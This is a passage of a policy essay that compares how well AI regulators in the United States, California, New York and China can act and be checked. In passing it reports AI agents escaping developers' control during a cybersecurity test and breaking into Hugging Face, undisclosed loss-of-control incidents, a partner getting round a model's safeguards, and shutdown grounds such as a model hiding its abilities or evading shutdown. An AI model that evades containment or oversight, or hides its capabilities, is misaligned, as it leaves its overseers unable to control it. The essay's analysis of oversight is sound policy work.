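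The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to win in both courts to be free of the designation, and it won in only one. The power comes from a purchasing law, but it is also a form of AI policy. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military business can't safely insist on limits that the secretary dislikes. Congress has not written the limits that Anthropic wanted, so excluding the company removed a restriction without putting a public one in its place. Some people will still welcome the ruling's effect on developers, since limits on surveillance and weapons arguably belong in legislation.

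### Chip licences

Export control gives the Commerce Department similar freedom. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies could previously rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, may now need an American licence for its chips because it has Chinese customers.

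The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the rule and runs the licensing. The title of a November summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect before the bureau had considered public comments. Congress allowed this in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them.

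The act lets the government restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or when this is necessary to further American foreign policy significantly. These tests are so broad that almost any advanced chip could meet one of them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review licence applications alongside Commerce. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and may reach the president, to whom all four departments answer.

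A company that is refused a licence can appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but it can't use that appeal to challenge the rule itself. The under secretary's decision is final within the department. A court will hear a claim that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but will rarely review whether a refusal was reasonable. Licence files are generally confidential, so rivals and journalists can't easily compare decisions.

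Such decisions can change quickly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government said it would grant the licences. No court ruling or vote in Congress brought about the reversal. Huang's access to the president restrained the bureau but did not make it answerable to the public.

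The bureau can refuse a licence much more easily than it can find out who is using a chip. Its 2025 budget of about $191 million covered controls on everything from machine tools to semiconductors. Under the new rule, it must also learn who the customers of foreign data centres are, and some of those data centres may rent out computing power through intermediaries. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison, but penalties deter only those who expect the bureau to catch them.

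### California's law and its lawsuit

California regulates frontier developers directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments
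- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The act also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The duty to report on internal use is valuable because the EU's AI Office may lack authority over a model a company never sells.

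Two existing California bodies administer the act. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, while the EU's cap is at least 3%. The act created no team to test models and gives neither body the power to halt a release, so California's mandate is mostly to make developers truthfully disclose what they do.

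California's biggest AI case so far relies on much older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

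OpenAI responds that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single it out. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI may be right that its rivals have similar failures, but that would not excuse misleading the public about its own. That part of the case depends least on how dangerous the technology is.

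The frontier act may be hard to apply to the break-in. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the break-in caused no known injuries. It also covers models that deceive their developer, except in evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test during the break-in. Bonta could still argue that the company broke its published safety plan or made false statements. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful practice.

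The older law's penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but the total depends on how courts count violations. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh because the judge counted each misleading communication. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and a court to order changes in its practices. An order to change its practices could regulate OpenAI's model testing more closely than the frontier act does.

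Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued less than seven weeks later. This shows that the state has enough lawyers to start a case against one of the richest AI companies. Winning will require experts who can explain to a judge how OpenAI should have contained its agents, and OpenAI can afford to hire many experts of its own.

California's attorney general is also easier to stop than the Pentagon. The state has to persuade a judge before OpenAI pays or changes anything, whereas Anthropic lost its government business first and had to persuade judges afterwards. OpenAI can appeal, and California's voters elect the attorney general.

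### New York's law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same revenue threshold and require large developers to publish their safety plans. Under the New York law, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

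New York differs most in giving the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules and charge developers for its costs, so its funding should not depend entirely on the state budget. The department already practises the kind of supervision that Wills recommends for AI. But bank examiners may not be able to judge a model's safety tests, and the law does not require developers to let the office run its own tests. The number of technical specialists the office hires in 2027 will be the first useful evidence of its capacity.

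### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pass a law overriding both frontier laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and supporters of an override failed to get one into that December's defence bill.

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national framework that would stop states from regulating AI development.

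An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince judges, perhaps by arguing that California is regulating commerce in other states. That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised elsewhere. A smaller state could still drop a bill to avoid losing federal money.

Even a successful override might not stop the lawsuit against OpenAI, because the White House framework would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, which also apply to AI companies. An override without new federal duties would remove the rules written for frontier models and leave the public to rely on lawsuits after harm has occurred. It would turn two new state regulators into absent ones, with no federal regulator to replace them.

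### A label for each authority

| Authority and power | Mandate | Capacity | Constraint | Provisional type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government: safety of new frontier models | None | Some testing, by consent | Weak where results are secret | Absent, with an advisory institute |
| Pentagon: exclusion under section 3252 | Narrow | High | A court overturned the decision | Shackled |
| Pentagon: exclusion under the 2018 act | Broad | High | Deferential review by one court | Close to despotic |
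| Commerce Department: refusing chip licences | Broad | High | Mostly internal appeals | Close to despotic |
| Commerce Department: tracing the use of chips abroad | Broad | Doubtful | Mostly internal appeals | Possibly paper |
| California: consumer and nuisance law | General | Good for lawsuits, unproven on technical evidence | Courts and voters | Shackled |
| California: frontier act | Disclosure and incidents | Largely untested | Courts and voters | Too early to choose between shackled and paper |
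| New York: frontier act | From January 2027 | Unknown | Courts and voters | Absent until then |

"Close to despotic" is a judgement about current law. If the full appeals court rehears Anthropic's case and adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will be a good example of a shackled authority, though one that was restrained slowly. If the court declines, the Supreme Court and Congress could still step in. The Commerce Department's position is more settled, because Congress chose to keep most export decisions out of the courts.

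The two federal powers over AI that are hardest to challenge are the Pentagon's power to punish a developer for limiting what its model does and the Commerce Department's power to decide who gets the chips to train one. Acemoglu and Robinson's label for the whole country, a Shackled Leviathan, would obscure both. Calling the country's AI regulator absent would be accurate about the safety of new models, since neither power requires anyone to check whether a finished model is safe. But that label wouldn't fit the experience of Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon business under a law about suppliers.

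## China's AI regulators

A company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. No authority in the United States or the EU has that power over an ordinary chatbot, and Chinese citizens can't vote out the people who hold it. China's regulators are therefore commonly seen as the despotic case, which is about right for political content. The label is much less convincing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, because no Chinese body seems to have both the expertise to assess them and the authority to act.

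### Who holds which power

The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, oversees the CAC through that commission. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

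Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. Several other bodies have powers of their own:

| Body | Main powers over AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes most binding rules and clears generative AI services for public use |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy, supports technical standards and co-signs the CAC's rules |
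| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates cybercrime and enforces network security |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports of technology |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries |

The NDRC apparently received its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared, but the government never announced it, and Sheehan can't confirm how it works.

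China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. A new statutory article requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties. Those come mostly from rules that the CAC and other agencies wrote under broad laws on cybersecurity and data. The CAC can largely write its own mandate, even though a mandate is supposed to let outsiders know what a regulator may do.

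### Getting a chatbot approved

The 2023 rules on generative AI require approval for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which takes in practically any general chatbot. For a company with its own model, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm with the CAC, with a description and a self-assessment. This duty comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
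2. It tests its training data and its model against a technical standard and writes a security assessment.
3. It gives the assessment to the cyberspace office of its province, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and accounts that let officials try the service.
4. The provincial office and then the CAC review the documents and run their own tests. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list.
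5. After launch, the company labels what the model produces and displays the model's name and filing number.

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a standard that shows what the content tests involve. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample must be acceptable. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it gets. Because a company could pass both tests by making its model refuse anything political, the standard also requires 500 questions on subjects such as China's history and political system, and the model may refuse at most 5% of them.

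Companies must check their training data too. CoinGeek's *China proposes new regulations for generative AI focusing on data security evaluation* describes an early draft that set a 5% limit on illegal and harmful material. The 2024 version applies that limit to each source of data. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

The labelling rules have applied since September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. A user can ask for a copy without the noticeable label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

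An app that simply calls a model already on the CAC's list can skip most of this and register with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October. Subtracting the June totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the figures for July and August:

| Period in 2026 | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered with local offices |
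|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

Local registrations more than tripled while national filings hardly rose. The CAC may have reached the limit of what it can process, or companies may be building more apps on models that have already passed. Outsiders cannot calculate the CAC's workload because its notices list only the services that passed, not the number of applications waiting or refused.

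Recent enforcement is harder to follow than approvals. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other products, but that total could include anything from warnings to bans. The clearest effect in 2026 came without a publicised case. After China introduced rules on human-like chatbots, some major platforms suspended their role-play characters pending further review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Only one of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October was human-like.

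### Controlling content and assessing danger

The CAC can clearly carry out its decisions about content. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data and cybersecurity laws, a year after opening its review. It doesn't need a huge staff to supervise chatbots, because companies write the first assessment, run the first tests and maintain the keyword lists. Provincial offices then do much of the checking. Shanghai alone had registered 211 services by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). For technical help the CAC can call on TC260 and on CNCERT, the national body that coordinates responses to cyber incidents.

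There seems to be no public figure for how many people test models, but the number of filings gives some indication of how thorough the tests are. At the 60 staff-weeks per model assumed in the earlier backlog example, testing 133 services in two months would take about 1,000 full-time testers. Most reviews are probably much shorter than that, unless the CAC and its local offices have a far larger testing staff than any known safety institute. A few people can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and mark the answers within days, but they could not find out in that time whether the model can run a cyberattack by itself.

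Sheehan explains that the CAC built its registration and testing system to stop AI from upsetting the existing controls on online content. It started to look at psychological harm, cyberattacks and AI agents as well only in roughly the past two years. In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT published the second version of a framework that covers biological and nuclear misuse and loss of human control. A new TC260 working group is turning the framework into technical standards, and Sheehan expects the group to become important.

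China has AI standards but does not yet have a regulator that can test a frontier model and act on the result. Asia Society concludes that China, like the United States, lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Some Chinese institutions have expertise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country abroad as something like a safety institute, is a network of such institutions and does no testing itself. Asia Society also sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with developers as the American center, CAISI, has. The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, so some work on dangerous capabilities may be secret.

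The industry ministry's ethics rules of April 2026, which nine other agencies signed, rely mainly on institutions to review their own research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The 2023 generative AI rules don't cover models that a company develops but never offers to the public. The EU has a similar gap.

The CAC has such wide discretion over filings that it could probably still keep a model off the Chinese market if it thought the model dangerous. But it would have to discover the danger first, and no rule requires it to look for one. On dangerous capabilities, China's regulator therefore looks more absent than despotic, though the country has several advisory bodies.

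### What a company or citizen can do

Chinese law lets people and companies sue government agencies but not directly challenge a generally binding rule, so nobody can ask a court to strike down the generative AI rules. A company whose filing failed could ask the CAC to reconsider and then sue, but no AI company is publicly known to have done so. One reason is that the company will need the CAC's approval again for its next model. Another is that the Party supervises the courts as well as the CAC.

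A company that is refused approval may also have little to appeal against. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a Hangzhou developer had failed an official audit without learning exactly why. The developer asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt after several months. DiDi received a formal decision that it could have contested, but it announced that it sincerely accepted its fine.

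Chinese courts sometimes protect people from AI companies. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan because an AI product had copied the actor's voice without permission. Such rulings restrain companies but do not limit the regulator's discretion.

Consultation is the strongest evidence that the CAC has some outside check. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies took part in the process that led to the algorithm and deepfake rules. In 2020 a magazine investigated food-delivery apps that set riders ever tighter deadlines, and the following year's algorithm rules included a clause protecting such workers. Society therefore has real influence on the rules, and the Party does not dictate every clause.

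Journalists' influence has limits, however. The Carnegie Endowment also found that the Party's long-standing worry about online content first prompted both sets of rules, and an earlier Carnegie paper (2023) identified control of information as a central goal. A journalist who exposes bad conditions for riders gives the government a reason to discipline a company, but censors would remove an article calling for chatbots to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, because it would attack the purpose of the system.

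### Two softened proposals

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. By the time the rules came out in July, to take effect on 15 August, they were considerably easier to satisfy:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective measures to improve it |
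| Unlawful output | Companies retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies retrain it or take similar steps, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine |
| Models not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

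Some of the draft's demands were close to impossible to meet, since no developer could guarantee that a language model's output was always true. Companies and academics pointed this out, and the CAC changed the text. But other agencies had also become involved. The CAC had issued the draft alone, while seven agencies signed the final version, with the NDRC listed second. According to Sheehan, China's leaders were alarmed by the gap with the United States after ChatGPT and had begun to give more priority to developing the industry.

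The export rules of 2026 took longer to negotiate. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June, led by the Ministry of Commerce and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft of 16 October covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Others, such as AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, would need a licence.

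The exemptions cover most of the ways Chinese AI companies reach foreign customers. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) carries the ministry's explanation of how it would treat technology on the restricted list:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Selling access to a model through a programming interface, an app or a website | Not covered |
| Sharing technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Not covered |
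| Releasing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Building and running the company's own data centre abroad, or joint research using foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model abroad | Licence, automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |

The ministry's spokesperson added that officials had fully heard the main companies before publishing the draft. Officials did not wait to hear from everyone else. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting anything on the list, even though it is still a draft, and they must judge for themselves whether they are covered. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported nine days later that the two developers had clearance to take their models abroad. The news came through state media, and an account linked to the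 state broadcaster added that companies could continue business as usual. A smaller company cannot cite this in court, although it is reassuring for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

These concessions could mean that companies can check the regulator's power, or only that the state wants a successful AI industry and listens to people who know how to build one. A concession that went against the state's own interest would be evidence for the first explanation, but neither episode contains one. In 2023 the agencies relaxed the demands that would have held back development and kept the political ones. The export draft lets companies earn money abroad as long as the model stays on servers they control, and bans the transfers that worry the security services.

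*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the generative AI rules offer the Chinese public little protection and serve largely to enable the industry, by signalling the state's support and helping to coordinate those involved. That would suggest a captured regulator more than a shackled one. But a captured regulator does what the industry wants even when the government would prefer otherwise, and Chinese technology companies lost badly when the leadership cracked down on them between 2020 and 2022. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, the major developers all side with the NDRC but depend on the CAC for permission to operate. They can use one part of the state to moderate another as long as the leadership allows it.

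Agencies in Beijing check one another, and Asia Society thinks the system is fragmented by design. These checks make policy less arbitrary than it would be under a single all-powerful ministry. But they don't give anyone outside the state a way to stop the CAC, so "despotic" is the right label for its control of content.

### Whether unchecked regulators build less capacity

Acemoglu and Robinson predict that a state that competes with a strong society will end up with more capacity than one that does not. The CAC at first seems to be a counterexample, because it has cleared more than 1,200 services, while the EU's AI Office has yet to complete any publicly known evaluation of a model.

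This would not surprise several scholars. In 1984, Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with society, from infrastructural power, which lets them carry out decisions across the country. In Mann's view, a state can have plenty of both, as the Soviet Union did. Francis Fukuyama argues in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) that China built a capable, impersonal bureaucracy about two thousand years ago without the rule of law or accountable government. Yuen Yuen Ang's *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) credits much of China's growth to local officials who improvised within limits set by Beijing. Ang's account fits AI fairly well, since provincial offices handle a fast-growing share of the work. If these scholars are right, competition with society is only one way to build a capable state.

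The comparison with the AI Office doesn't refute the prediction, though, because the two bodies do different jobs. European and American regulators have no mandate to approve each chatbot's political answers, so not doing it doesn't mean they lack capacity. The theory also doesn't imply that a despotic state must be weak.

Dangerous capabilities are a fairer subject for comparison, because both kinds of government say they care about them. The evidence here slightly favors Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Nothing public suggests that a Chinese agency has tested frontier models as extensively as the UK's institute. The theory also offers a plausible reason, that the CAC built what the Party needed and nobody outside could make it build anything else. A Chinese newspaper can't easily run a series on the regulator's failure to test for biological risks, and no opposition politician will take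 it up.

But the United States is also a Shackled Leviathan, and in 2026 it curbed its own testing center. One good institute that cannot compel anyone, in one shackled state, is weak evidence for a general law about states. China also had less reason to hurry, because the most capable models were American. Chinese regulators have also begun to widen their tests without any visible pressure from society.

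The prediction would be seriously weakened if a Chinese body with the power to stop a release became good at evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities before any comparable body in a democracy did. TC260's new standards make that possible within a few years. Outsiders might not notice, since a security ministry that ran such tests would have no duty to publish the results.

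## Moving a regulator from paper to shackled

A new regulator may be weak only because it has had no time to recruit, but if it stays weak for years, somebody probably prefers it that way. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute Colombia's weak state to reluctance "from the bottom" and "from the top", and both occur in AI policy.

### Who wants a weak regulator

In the United States, fear of an AI regulator that nobody could control comes mostly from writers who distrust federal power. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that worry about AI catastrophes could normalize emergency powers before any emergency happens. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called the June order on cyber testing an elaborate bureaucratic instrument and cited the Atlantic Council's complaint that classified criteria and executive discretion leave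 nobody accountable. Others fear that AI companies would capture the regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) argues that companies such as Anthropic want regulation because it would protect their position.

The wider public seems less worried about strong regulation. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The poll gives little sign of popular resistance, though someone can want a pause and still distrust the agency that would enforce it. As in Colombia, the evidence "from the bottom" comes mainly from people who already have a public platform.

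Reluctance from the top is easier to document. The June order gave the cybersecurity agency CISA a share of the testing work, but the Brennan Center notes that the White House's latest budget would cut the agency's funding by another $700 million. The order doesn't explain how CISA will staff its new duties. In Canada, a member of the government's AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety. That shows the government's priorities, but not that anyone gains from a weak regulator.

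Companies have a more direct interest. In October Anthropic reportedly gave American lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose imminent, catastrophic risks. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said the bill would let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. A company that drafts its own regulator's powers has an obvious reason to keep them narrow. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the draft could also reflect a fear of broad power in the wrong hands.

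These signs help to tell reluctance from newness:

| Evidence | Merely new | Reluctance from the bottom | Reluctance from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Grows as duties begin | Critics oppose money and powers alike | Shrinks or stalls as duties grow |
| Senior posts | Filling up | No clear pattern | Empty for long periods |
| Effect of offering stronger checks | Little | Opposition softens | Opposition finds new grounds |

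CISA was created in 2018 and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office, so being new can't explain its condition. The last row is the most useful because legislators can try it. If a regulator's powers expire and courts can overrule it, people who sincerely fear an unaccountable regulator should mind it less, though people who profit from its weakness will still object.

Legislators can sometimes overcome leaders' reluctance to regulate by bargaining. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* argues that Republicans who want to override state AI laws would need the votes of about seven Democratic senators, and would have to offer them substantive federal rules in return. It adds that such a deal probably won't happen.

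### One shock, opposite effects

Disasters can overcome both kinds of reluctance, but they don't always produce a better regulator. In their 2023 model, Acemoglu and Robinson treat a threat such as war as a sudden addition to state capacity. The result depends on where the country started. The Habsburg threat led the Swiss cantons to accept more central authority, which they could still control. The Thirty Years War helped push Prussia out of balance and into despotism. Montenegro's clans tried to coordinate against the Ottomans, but never enough to create a state.

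The cost figures from Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation show how this works, if the prize is set at 1 as in their basic model. Keeping capacity constant costs 0.65 at the margin, and the return to capacity falls to that level when the gap between state and society is about 0.40. If both sides are above the threshold of 0.35, they both grow when the gap is smaller than this and both decline when it is larger. The table adds 0.25 to state capacity in three invented countries:

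| Society and state at the start | Outcome without the shock | Society and state after the shock | Outcome after the shock | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.05 | Weak | 0.80 and 0.30 | Weak | Montenegro |
| 0.70 and 0.20 | Weak | 0.70 and 0.45 | Inclusive | Switzerland |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | Inclusive | 0.40 and 0.85 | Despotic | Prussia |

In the last row, society's capacity decays to zero and the state's eventually falls to about 0.40, so the shock leaves the state weaker in the long run than it would otherwise have been.

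Nobody has shown that agencies follow these equations, so for regulators the result is only a hypothesis. It suggests that legislators should examine who will receive an emergency power, and what already restrains the recipient, as closely as they examine the emergency.

The summer of 2026 was such a shock. By late August, according to LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* explains that the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*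 (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California revived the idea of a kill switch, which he had vetoed in 2024.

California has strong courts and elections but no team that can test a model. In November its government proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing, a power to order an immediate shutdown and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). These powers could move a weak regulator into the corridor. But without testers, California would probably end up like Montenegro, with new authority it can't use.

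The federal executive starts from a different position. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, calls this the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model. The government said a trusted partner had got round the model's safeguards in a way that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic called it a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared. There was no independent technical standard for deciding who was right.

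Ten days earlier, Trump's order on cyber testing had stated that its testing section did not authorise mandatory licensing. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, despite the order, frontier developers now need explicit government approval in practice. A further shutdown power could push such an executive towards despotism. But a statute could also restrain the executive if Congress defined the grounds for a shutdown and closed off the improvised route through export law. This is why Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework.

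According to FindLaw, the Kill Switch Act's grounds for a shutdown include an AI system trying to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, or its actions causing at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in damage. Deaths are easy to count, but only after the harm has happened. Establishing that a model is hiding its abilities takes good testers, and CISA, the part of Homeland Security with the relevant expertise, has been shrinking. Without enough of that expertise, the department may never use its power to switch off a model, or may use it because of a rumour.

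CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory shutdown controls would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s American plan for encrypted telephones to which the government would hold the keys. The comparison is a fair warning about controls that an outsider could trigger remotely, but it has less force against a rule requiring developers to be able to stop their own models.

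### Capacity first or checks first

Reformers who agree that a regulator is too weak may still disagree about what to add first. Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that a country becomes unstable when political participation grows faster than its institutions, so it should build the institutions early. Francis Fukuyama's order, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe it in their 2016 paper, is slightly different, with the rule of law first, then state capacity, then democracy. In their 2023 paper, they attribute "state strength first, democracy later" to both writers, which leaves out that Fukuyama's state is bound by law from early on.

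Acemoglu and Robinson think a state's capacity and popular control over it have to grow together. They say that explaining the state only by elites' interests is like explaining a market with only the supply curve. They argue that people in early modern England, like those in Athens, let the state grow because they trusted that they could control it.

For a new AI agency, the three views imply different plans:

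- **Huntington:** Hire specialists and concentrate authority, and keep hearings and lawsuits few until the agency can do its job.
- **Fukuyama:** Settle the statute and the route to court before building up the staff, and leave public participation until later.
- **Acemoglu and Robinson:** Add each new power together with a check strong enough to restrain it.

Rwanda supports part of Huntington's case. Only two years after the 1994 genocide, the state was again administering the country at every level. But popular control has not followed. Paul Kagame won 95% of the vote in 2003 and 93.1% in 2010, while the government silenced the press and opposition parties. China's Cyberspace Administration likewise built an approval system for chatbots and has not since come under an outside check.

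Acemoglu and Robinson also cite the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse, who found that after communism, states built more capacity where parties competed, as in Hungary and Poland, than where one party dominated. Songhori's country scores seem to fit this finding. The scores for state and society rise together in the United Kingdom, while Colombia's largest move comes with the centralising constitution of 1886 and still takes it only to moderate levels. But the scores come from language models that may be repeating Acemoglu and Robinson's book, so they can't settle a dispute about it.

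The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a test at the scale of a single regulator. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The agency could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The same act gave companies the right to a hearing before the government refused a drug and to a court appeal afterwards. The agency therefore gained new power and a check on that power at the same time, and it became one of the strongest regulators in the world. This is only one case, and the appeals protected companies better than patients.

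The UK's AI Security Institute counts against a strict version of Acemoglu and Robinson's view, since it became good at testing models before it had any legal power or special checks. This was fairly safe because it can't compel anyone. The EU's AI Office has been subject to the courts from the start, and a shortage of staff, rather than lawsuits, holds it back. The evidence fits a compromise in which a regulator builds technical skill first but gets each power to compel only along with a matching check.

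Waiting too long to add the checks is also risky. Niu found a shaky link between better digital services and fewer visible incidents. If that link is real, an office may become harder to check as it becomes more efficient.

### Ways to add capacity

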